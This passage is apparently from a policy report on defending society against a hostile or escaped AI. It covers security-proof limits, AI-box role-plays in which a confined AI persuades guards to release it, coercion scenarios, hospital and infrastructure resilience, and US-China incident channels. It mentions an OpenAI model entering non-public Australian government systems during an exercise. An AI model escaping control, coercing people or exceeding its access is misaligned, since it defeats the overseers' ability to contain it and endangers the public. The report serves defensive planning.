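Their strongest argument is that defenders may not anticipate every attack. Every security proof starts from assumptions about what an attacker can do, and people base those assumptions on what they know. A superintelligence could succeed with an attack nobody had considered, even if the proof was valid. The designers of the Bell Labs machine had excellent mathematics but overlooked its electrical signals, which people noticed without superhuman intelligence. Gruetzemacher wants an exhaustive list of assumptions, but nobody could confirm that the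 list was complete.

Defenders might have little time to learn from weaker opponents. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professional to never losing to the strongest. If AI improved as quickly at hacking or strategy, engineers might still be testing defences against one generation of AI when a much more capable one arrived.

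Critics of the RAND paper add that several of its safeguards have already failed against people. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 even though their control systems were not connected to the internet. In role-plays during the 2000s, Yudkowsky pretended to be a confined AI and, using only text, persuaded several volunteers to release him. The role-plays are weak evidence because there were very few of them and some volunteers refused, but they count against relying on a single guard.

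Protecting a society is also much harder than protecting one message between Alice and Bob. An attacker could use water supplies, chemical plants, vehicles or weapons to hurt people, and many of the owners cannot afford elaborate security. A hostile AI might coerce people without deceiving them, by killing many and threatening to kill more unless the rest obeyed. Under that threat, three approvers might all give in even if they were honest and well informed.

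This last objection is the hardest for Vermeer and Heitzenrater to answer, because requiring more approvals and detecting the attack do not help when the attacker is already making open threats. They answer the others by arguing that an AI forced to use slow, uncertain methods gives people time to notice and respond. Gruetzemacher adds that the uncertainty might deter an AI from trying to take over. It might if the AI loses little by waiting, but an AI that expects people to replace it soon has less reason to be cautious.

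The critics are right that nobody can certify a defence against a superintelligence, and it would be reckless to build a superintelligence because a security plan looked sound in theory. But their argument applies much less to weaker systems, including the agents of July 2026, which needed particular servers and credentials to do harm. Halting development would give defenders more time, but they would still need these defences, because people could misuse or lose control of the models that already exist. Better defences would also reduce the damage if the halt failed.

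### Limits on how capable AI may become

A cap on capability would be less drastic than a permanent halt. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

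The companies would need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gave one correct word a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it with little computation during training, before the model has had a chance to act.

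Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

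Kaplan's objections are serious. The model behind most of the July attack was dangerous partly because OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent, and a perplexity score would not have shown that. A company could also stay within the limit by making its model worse at predicting the texts in the test. Perplexity might still be a useful warning sign alongside tests of hacking, persuasion and the ability to work without supervision.

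Even with a better measure, someone would still have to decide when safeguards are adequate, which is the harder half of OpenAI's proposal. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's threat models could help, because a developer would have to state which abilities its safeguards could withstand, and outsiders could test the claim. This could be demanding, because METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities to reach its reassuring conclusion in its October review of Anthropic, and a company asking to pass the next limit could not rely on them.

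## Keeping essential services running and recovering afterwards

A hostile AI could do far more harm to a society whose hospitals and water companies stop working when their networks fail. Resilience, the ability of infrastructure and institutions to withstand an attack and recover, limits that harm. It also makes leaders more willing to order a disruptive shutdown, because people can bear the consequences. Gruetzemacher counts this as an indirect way of reducing the risk from AI.

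Suppose officials could stop a suspected hostile AI by shutting down a region's networks for five days. The shutdown would kill C people, mostly through missed treatment. If the AI is really hostile and officials wait, it will kill D people. If p is the probability that the AI is hostile, the shutdown saves more lives than it costs when:

p > C ÷ D

If an attack would cause 1,000 units of harm and a shutdown would cause 300, officials should be at least 30% sure that an attack is happening before they order a shutdown. If better preparation reduced the harm from a shutdown to 30 units, they would need to be only 3% sure and could act much earlier. These thresholds assume that the shutdown would stop the attack from causing harm. A less harmful shutdown is also easier to order on weak evidence, so preparation makes legal limits on the power to order one more important.

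### A hospital without its network

Criminals often launch cyberattacks on hospitals, so planners can learn from real cases. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when an attack forces a hospital to work without its computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million. A plan that covers only a few days is therefore much too short.

In 2020 the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, took a step that closely resembled deliberate containment when it disconnected one of its hospitals to stop malicious software from spreading to the others. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes how radiologists there wrote orders and reports on paper, looked at scans on the scanner's own screen, and saved them on CDs and DVDs. Staff communicated by phone and fax. Once the network returned, they had to match everything to the right patient's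 records, send the images to the archive by hand and dictate the reports again.

Some of the first systems to fail in a hospital cyberattack have little to do with medical records. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* collects reports of broken pagers, doors that would not open, and patients whom staff lost track of because the bed-monitoring system was down. At a hospital in Dax, France, staff could no longer verify which instruments were sterile and had to cancel operations. Many of the other examples come from social media, so they indicate what can go wrong but not how often.

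The table applies these lessons to a hospital that loses its networks and AI tools. The timings are illustrative.

| Time | What fails | Manual backup | What staff need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Pagers, electronic doors, bed monitoring | Handheld radios, keys, extra staff on the wards | Charged radios and a named person in charge |
| First day | Patient records, prescriptions, laboratory results | Paper charts, samples carried by hand | Recent printouts of each patient's medicines and allergies |
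| Days 2 to 4 | Sterilisation records, blood fridges, ordering | Handwritten logs, thermometers, orders by phone or courier | Spare sterile instruments and suppliers' details on paper |
| Day 5 onwards | Drug supplies, staff stamina | Rationing, relief shifts, postponed operations | Larger stocks and agreements to share staff |

A hospital that uses AI to write notes or read scans would also need enough people to do that work if the AI failed. Losing only the AI would be much easier to manage than a wider outage, because staff would still have their records and phones.

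Working on paper is slow and makes mistakes more likely. Delayed care is the most common effect on patients in the studies that *Cybersecurity in Healthcare* reviews, and a few of those studies note a risk of medication errors. Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack* that little is known about how psychiatric hospitals can prescribe safely when their electronic systems fail.

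Practising with paper backups matters as much as having them. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* describes a workshop where clinicians recalled the chaos of switching to paper at night, with no clear leader or procedure. Senior staff suggested "battle bags" of equipment and cards listing each person's tasks, which hospitals already use for other major incidents. These are cheap, and any hospital could prepare them within weeks.

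Hospitals also cope with cyberattacks by sending patients elsewhere. In October 2026, New Mexico's only top-level trauma centre diverted ambulances and its health system cancelled clinic appointments (EMS1, *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances*, 2026). The same month, a small Nebraska hospital kept its emergency room open but diverted critical patients (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026).

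Diverting patients works only if other hospitals are running normally. The WannaCry worm of 2017 hit about 50 British hospitals at once and led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. A national network shutdown would affect every hospital. George Franco, a retired US Army officer, argues in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that disaster relief has the same weakness. The United States usually sends help from unaffected regions, but an AI-enabled attack could create crises everywhere at the same time, leaving each community to rely largely on itself.

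### Water, power, food and medicine

Even a hospital with excellent paper procedures needs running water. Tankers and bottled water can keep it open for a while, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). But if hundreds of thousands of customers lose water, or the outage lasts for weeks, the usual response may not be enough and officials may have to consider evacuation. In one of the register's scenarios, an attacker destroys a water company's ability to monitor and control its equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that recovery could take several months and people could die. To keep some water flowing, the company would need engineers who can operate pumps and valves and test the water by hand.

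A national power cut would quickly cause water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications to fail too. Backup generators help only while they have fuel, and many fuel depots need electricity to pump it. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators restored nearly all of it by the next morning, partly by using hydroelectric stations and connections to France and Morocco. After a hostile AI attack, neighbouring countries might have no power to spare or might have cut those connections on purpose. Gruetzemacher says that losing natural gas could be especially dangerous in cold places in winter.

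Supplies of food and medicine depend on computers for ordering, delivery and payment. Gruetzemacher expects that only days of digital disruption could cause severe shortages. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. Stockpiles would have to last as long as a realistic outage. A pharmacy with a week's supply of insulin could not cover the 24 days that the average attack on a hospital lasts.

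Stocks are of little use if nobody can sell or move them. In 2021, an attack disrupted the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for five days. Franco thinks a key mistake may have been not having a plan for shutting down and restarting by hand. Governments could also agree beforehand to guarantee payment for essential deliveries, so that suppliers that cannot send bills have less reason to stop.

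### Communications and continuity of government

Franco recommends a US military method called PACE, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A water company might normally use the internet, with satellite phones as the first backup, then handheld radios, and finally drivers carrying written messages. Each backup should depend on different equipment, because two phone networks that share a power supply can fail together. Without such a plan, people improvise, as clinicians in South Africa did when they turned to Gmail and social media during an attack. This put patients' privacy at risk and would have been impossible in an internet shutdown.

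Governments also need backups to keep lawful authority working when leaders, offices or communications are unavailable, which is known as continuity of government. Officials need named successors, paper copies of emergency orders and contact lists, and a way to prove that an order is genuine. Gruetzemacher doubts that existing plans would work in a nationwide crisis, because officials have to plan for enormous disruption under political constraints. Britain is reviving its "War Books", Cold War-era plans for what each department should do in a conflict. These could be a good basis for AI emergency plans if departments rehearse them without their usual networks.

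### Public warnings that people can trust

In January 2026 the British government sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly during a storm, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). These alerts reach people quickly, but they need a working mobile network, and a hostile AI might be able to send false ones.

Even an accidental false alert is hard to correct. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. An attacker could also forge the correction.

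Officials should therefore tell people before a crisis how to confirm a message. They could name a radio station that will broadcast at fixed times and public buildings that will post printed notices. People shouldn't have to confirm every alert, since a family that waits for the radio during a flash flood may drown. They could be asked to confirm only instructions that would especially help an attacker, such as reconnecting equipment or handing over supplies. This would work only if many people knew the rule beforehand, so officials would need to put it in leaflets and have schools practise it.

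### Whether national programmes plan for AI

Britain's resilience programme is broad. The government has run its largest pandemic exercise, assessed 23 national emergency capabilities, and started a Home Defence Programme that joins military and civilian planning. It plans to hold a national home defence exercise and publish new advice for households. The Cabinet Office's July report discusses AI mainly as a long-term challenge that brings deepfakes and risks to jobs and social trust.

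The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* contains 95 risks and scenarios. New entries cover failures of widely used digital systems, disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on water systems. The register's guide classes AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, while floods and terrorist attacks are acute risks that require an emergency response. In a parliamentary answer in February 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis said that a separate register in the technology department includes loss-of-control scenarios, but he did not say whether the national register would include them.

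The government plans for consequences that many emergencies share, which is reasonable because a hospital's plan for losing power should work whatever caused the outage. But planners may then assume that the cause will not interfere with the recovery and that the government will be trying to restore networks. In an AI emergency, the AI could disrupt the recovery, and the government may have to keep networks off. An acute scenario in the register would give local planners a reason to prepare for both possibilities.

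The UK government has set out five AI scenarios for 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a "take-off", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. They are meant for long-term policy, so a hospital can't use them to decide how much insulin to store.

In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for national resilience, but Gruetzemacher says the public cannot tell whether its plans would survive a nationwide loss of infrastructure. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, described "persistent under-investment in defense and resilience" in testimony to Congress. Franco recommends learning from Sweden and Taiwan, which have comprehensive civil defence programmes.

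International planning has similar gaps. *When digital systems fail*, a report by the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) and its partners, describes a large, escalating failure of critical digital systems, or "digital pandemic", as plausible. Existing arrangements are not designed to manage one. The report recommends mapping which services depend on each other. This would also help officials choose what to shut down and what to restore first.

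### Which services return first

Services that others depend on should be restored first. Operators would usually start with power to control rooms, hospitals and water pumps, and with the communications that operators need to coordinate. Fuel, payments and deliveries of food and medicine could follow, and most offices could wait. Gruetzemacher lists government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as the priorities, but only for a society prepared well enough to have kept its more basic services running.

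Each organisation also needs its own order for restoring services. PwC's *Connecting for continuity in crisis*, written for Britain's National Preparedness Commission, recommends working out a "minimum viable company", the smallest set of activities that lets a business keep operating. For a hospital, this might be emergency care, blood, medicines and a reliable list of patients. Without a plan, managers may restore whatever is easiest first. *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the hospital's phones and pharmacy payments were working again while prescriptions were still delayed, though outsiders cannot tell whether the hospital chose that order.

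Recovery from a cyberattack can take months even when the attacker helps. In 2021, criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's health service, then gave it the decryption key for free within a week. The service still needed about four months to restore all its servers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them one by one, even though no attacker was trying to undo the repairs.

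### How to check that systems are clean

After technicians reinstall the software and replace the passwords, they still have to restore data from a copy made before the intrusion. An older copy is more likely to be clean but is missing more of the recent records. The Nebraska hospital replaced its computers and network, but hospitals across a whole country may not be able to do the same if they all need new equipment at once.

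Clean software can still contain false data. A hostile AI might have changed some patients' doses, and those changes could survive in the backups. Staff can compare a random sample of *n* records with paper copies. If an attacker altered a share *f* of all records, the chance of finding at least one altered record is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If an attacker has changed 1% of all records, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. If the attacker changed only 10 records out of 100,000, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling can therefore detect widespread tampering but will probably miss a few well-chosen changes. For dangerous medicines, a pharmacist should check every dose against paper records or a log that the AI could not alter.

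Speed is only one measure of a good recovery. Gruetzemacher warns against a recovery that restores infrastructure but concentrates power or leaves people with fewer choices. For example, if a government took control of all large data centres during the emergency, it should set a date for returning them.

### Keeping human skills as AI does more of the work

Manual backups help only if people still know how to use them, and people may lose those skills as they gradually come to depend on AI.

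Some early evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The result is still a good reason to measure how well people work without AI before an emergency forces them to.

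Regular practice is the obvious remedy. A hospital could have each ward work on paper for one shift a year, with extra staff to keep patients safe, and have doctors read some scans before seeing the AI's opinion. One big exercise is not enough, because if a fifth of the staff leave each year, only about half of those who attended will still be there three years later. Practice takes time and makes work less efficient, so managers under pressure are likely to cancel it unless a regulator requires it.

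Supervising AI does not replace practice at doing the work without it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. That would keep people involved, but a pharmacist who approves an AI's prescriptions all day may still struggle to calculate a dose by hand.

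### The sceptics' case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best-known advocates of resilience, and they doubt the idea of superintelligence. They think AI will not become more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. They would prevent disasters by limiting the power that AI systems acquire, however capable those systems are. Since nobody can reliably predict the risks of a new technology, they want societies to prepare to limit the damage.

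They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through technical expertise in government and research on AI risks
- direct defences that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection
- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, including through open-weight models and competing regulators

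They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI. They consider nonproliferation brittle because one leak or a cheaper way to train models could defeat it. If many services rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model could also affect all those services. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-enabled attacks. They want AI to help test such systems for weaknesses, and they want people who report flaws to be rewarded.

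They also explain why governments have done too little. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to work together for years, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. The explanation is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the verdict on catastrophic risks in Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that "we have work to do but we're on track". That some clinicians have no procedure for switching to paper is a reason to doubt this verdict.

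The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes much of this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the claims that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues has also weakened one of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a small donation is very different from a dangerous act.

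A deeper objection is that general resilience is too weak against a deliberate adversary. Unlike a storm, a hostile AI could wait until stockpiles are low, attack the backup generators first, and strike again when the repair crews arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the defence of the internet against worms, but those defenders faced human attackers and had years to improve their software. Paper charts would also do little against an engineered virus.

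Resilience cannot defeat a hostile AI, but it can give people time to do so. An AI cannot remotely change a printed list of medicines. If a town has three weeks of food and clean water, responders have three weeks to find the remaining copies of the AI. Resilience is therefore most valuable alongside containment. It can also complement nonproliferation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours tight controls on AI but acknowledges that they are not a permanent solution, and argues that they give policymakers time to make society more resilient.

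People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore support many of the same preparations. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for them. He expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so a country that recovers from them cheaply could gain more from AI than one that develops it first. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policies may still be right, because defenders must keep up with attackers who are improving fast.

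The real conflict is over the fourth group. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open-weight releases might make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously while staying ready to change course. That advice is sound for competing regulators, which a government can merge again, but much weaker for the most capable open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies if the sceptics turn out to be wrong.

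## Cooperation and deterrence between states

Stocks of food and medicine can give responders time to find the remaining copies of a hostile AI, but some copies may be running in countries where those responders have no authority. A government would then need help from other states, including rivals, within hours or days. It would also have to convince them that a drastic step, such as cutting an undersea cable, was not the start of an attack.

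### Why one country cannot contain it alone

A government can order a shutdown only on its own territory, and copies abroad could return as soon as it reconnected its networks. Removal therefore has to succeed nearly everywhere. Suppose the AI has spread to 20 countries, and each has an independent 95% chance of removing every copy. The chance that all 20 succeed is:

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

If each country had a 99% chance, the total would rise to 82%. But a single country with a 50% chance would keep the total below 50% however well the others did. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to help poor ones search.

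Delays also give a hostile AI time to spread. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, a country that heard about it two days late would face 16 times as many.

AI incidents already cross borders. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, officials there might well have suspected American spies. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate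 escalation.

### What governments would have to share

The most urgent message is a warning. It could be very short, giving only the model involved, when it escaped, which systems it has reached and whom to call. A government would have to send it before being sure of the facts, and would hesitate if a mistaken warning brought embarrassment or retaliation.

Other countries would then need technical evidence to search their own networks, such as the addresses of machines the AI has used and the software flaws it has exploited. Sharing a flaw is risky because the recipient could use it for spying before anyone fixes it. A fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short number calculated from the file, is much safer to share because nobody can rebuild the model from it. A cloud company in another country could check its own files against the fingerprint without seeing the model. However,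 changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, so the method finds only exact copies.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests that the United States and China start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Fingerprints would suit that approach well.

Proving that a drastic step is not an attack is the hardest part. A state that had attacked on purpose could blame a rogue AI, so rivals have good reason to doubt any state that does. They would probably find actions that require a sacrifice more convincing than a message alone. For example, a government could shut down its own networks before asking others to do the same, keep its armed forces away from borders and let foreign experts examine the evidence.

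### Hotlines and the new US-China channel

The best-known crisis channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington relied on a telegraph messenger, and Lawfare recounts that the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, could only hope the messenger would not stop on the way. The two governments agreed on a direct link in 1963. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, and protected the messages with one-time pads that each side delivered through its embassy.

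In an AI emergency, a government would need to tell its rivals what its actions were for, as the United States did over the hotline in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet ships in the area could watch the aircraft. A government that released a program to hunt for a hostile AI would find it harder to show that the program was doing only what the government had promised.

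The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines, which date from 1998 and 2008. American officials reportedly used the newer one, between the two militaries, to reassure China during a war scare in 2020. According to Lawfare, it is hard to judge how well hotlines work, because most contacts are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without them. They fail when one side will not talk, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

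Official contacts about AI have also been fragile. The United States sent technical experts to the first talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had by then gone more than two years without official talks.

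In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The two governments' statements match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the leaders also agreed on a memorandum about crisis communications between their armed forces. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

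The incident channel is the most useful international measure of 2026 for a hostile AI emergency, but much of it is still undefined. EconoTimes reports that, as of 17 November, the two sides had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A workable rule might require an alert whenever an AI agent enters the other country's computers without permission, or whenever a developer cannot account for a copy of a powerful model's weights. Permanent officials should staff the channel so that it continues after the politicians who created it leave office.

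International alerts depend on how quickly companies detect incidents and report them to their own governments. The US government could not have told China about the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement could prevent an AI from starting a war by itself, but a person can still act on false information from AI. For example, TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026), citing military sources who spoke to CNN, reports that an AI error almost led American forces to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026. The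 headline may exaggerate how close the countries came to war, but a quick way to ask Beijing about the vessel would have been valuable.

The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a good opportunity to settle the channel's rules.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry makes binding international rules on AI nearly impossible for now. A crisis could change that quickly, but only briefly. The paper therefore calls for governments to draft treaties in advance and keep them ready to sign.

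A ready-made agreement would need a fixed core that sets out its scope, the main duties and how states would check compliance. Other parts would be modular, so negotiators could choose those that fit the crisis. The agreement would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. It could also set red lines to mark unacceptable risks, and crossing one would trigger agreed steps.

One example of a treaty drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits climate-warming gases used in refrigeration. A full American-led draft existed years before enough governments were willing to adopt it, and having the text ready made agreement faster. This is good evidence that drafting a treaty in advance can save negotiating time, but weaker evidence that it would help in an emergency lasting days, because the Kigali talks had no such deadline. For the first days of an AI crisis, a two-page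 agreement on whom to call, what evidence to send and how to announce a network shutdown would be more useful than a draft treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues compare several past crises and conclude that countries cooperate best when suitable institutions already exist.

| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency, where rivals could negotiate | Binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked |
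| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Coordinated rescues and stricter banking rules, with little say for poorer countries |
| WannaCry worm, 2017 | National cyber agencies and informal contacts between experts | A quick technical response but few new international arrangements |
| COVID-19 pandemic | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers | Separate national responses and disputes over blame |

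The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the accident, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states had adopted the convention, which requires them to report accidents whose radiation could cross borders. The convention has not always worked. In 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted over Europe, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident and no country reported one.

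Other countries could detect the ruthenium themselves. If an AI escaped control inside a foreign data centre, they would have no such evidence until it reached their own computers, so a duty to report the escape would be harder to enforce.

Wilkinson and colleagues find that states cooperate best when a crisis has a clear cause and harms all the major powers equally, and worst when they dispute its origin and can blame each other. A hostile AI would probably lead to disputes like those over COVID-19, since its origin might be uncertain at first and then turn out to be an American or Chinese company. States could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to treat the first days as a shared emergency and leave blame for a later investigation.

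Their view that rivalry blocks cooperation now looks slightly too pessimistic. Six months after they published it, Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel without a catastrophe to force them. But the channel is narrow and limits neither country's AI development, which is probably why both could accept it.

### Experts who can talk without waiting for diplomats

During the WannaCry attack, companies and the British government's new cyber agency shared information quickly and fairly informally. By the evening of the first day, an independent researcher had stopped the worm from spreading by buying a domain name that its code contacted. The response needed no treaty or minister because the right people could reach each other, but it also worked because the worm had a simple weakness.

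Chatham House proposes rapid-response teams of AI experts from allied countries, similar to those the World Health Organization sends to disease outbreaks. The teams would diagnose the problem and help governments coordinate. The international network of government AI safety institutes, which already test models together and have agreements with developers, would most likely host them. Countries could also jointly investigate an attack and announce the culprit, as Britain and the European Union did in December 2024 when they blamed Russia for a cyber threat.

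Starting with allies is realistic because they already share intelligence, but it leaves out China, whose help could matter most and which was not a founding member of the network. A separate link between American and Chinese scientists could partly fill this gap. Scientists from both countries have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and have agreed on some red lines. They could compare evidence informally while diplomats are still deciding what to say.

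Diplomatic back-channels similarly let politicians suggest an idea privately without committing to it. In an AI emergency, a minister might ask a rival government how it would react to a cable shutdown before ordering one. A hostile AI might try to forge such a conversation, so even informal contacts need a secure way to confirm who is speaking.

### The UN proposal and the Paris Call

Most countries are outside the US-China channel and have to rely on broader agreements. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

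The deadline is ambitious. Governments took more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, even after millions of people had died from COVID-19. Wilkinson and colleagues criticise it for omitting some important guidance and making other guidance non-binding. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to lead most of the work.

American opposition is a bigger obstacle. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without American support, a UN framework would not bind the government that has authority over most frontier developers. It could still help if it gave every country an emergency contact and a common form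 for reporting incidents, neither of which requires agreement on how to regulate AI.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is further along but also weak. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". But the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

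The promise to share alerts is the most relevant part, because companies will often learn about an incident before any government does. Without a deadline, a company could send an alert weeks later and still keep the promise. The signers could adopt California's 24-hour limit for the most dangerous incidents. Google's absence is a serious gap, because Google develops frontier models and runs one of the largest cloud services, where an escaped AI might try to hide.

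### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect threats to restrain states more reliably than promises would. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

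Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers already deter one another from building superintelligence, much as nuclear powers deter one another through the threat of mutual destruction. In their view, a state that built superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to overpower its rivals. Either outcome would put the rivals' survival at risk, so they would rather disable the project than wait. A state that expects this has little reason to start.

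They set out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly disrupt training so that the model performs poorly |
| Open cyberattack | Visibly disable data centres or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power stations that supply them |
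| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

The proposal aims to keep these threats from leading to war. States would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They would build large data centres far from cities. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and AI inspectors might eventually check a site without revealing its secrets. Rivals could also share an off switch for dangerous projects, so that stopping them relied on cooperation rather than threats.

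### Whether the threat is credible

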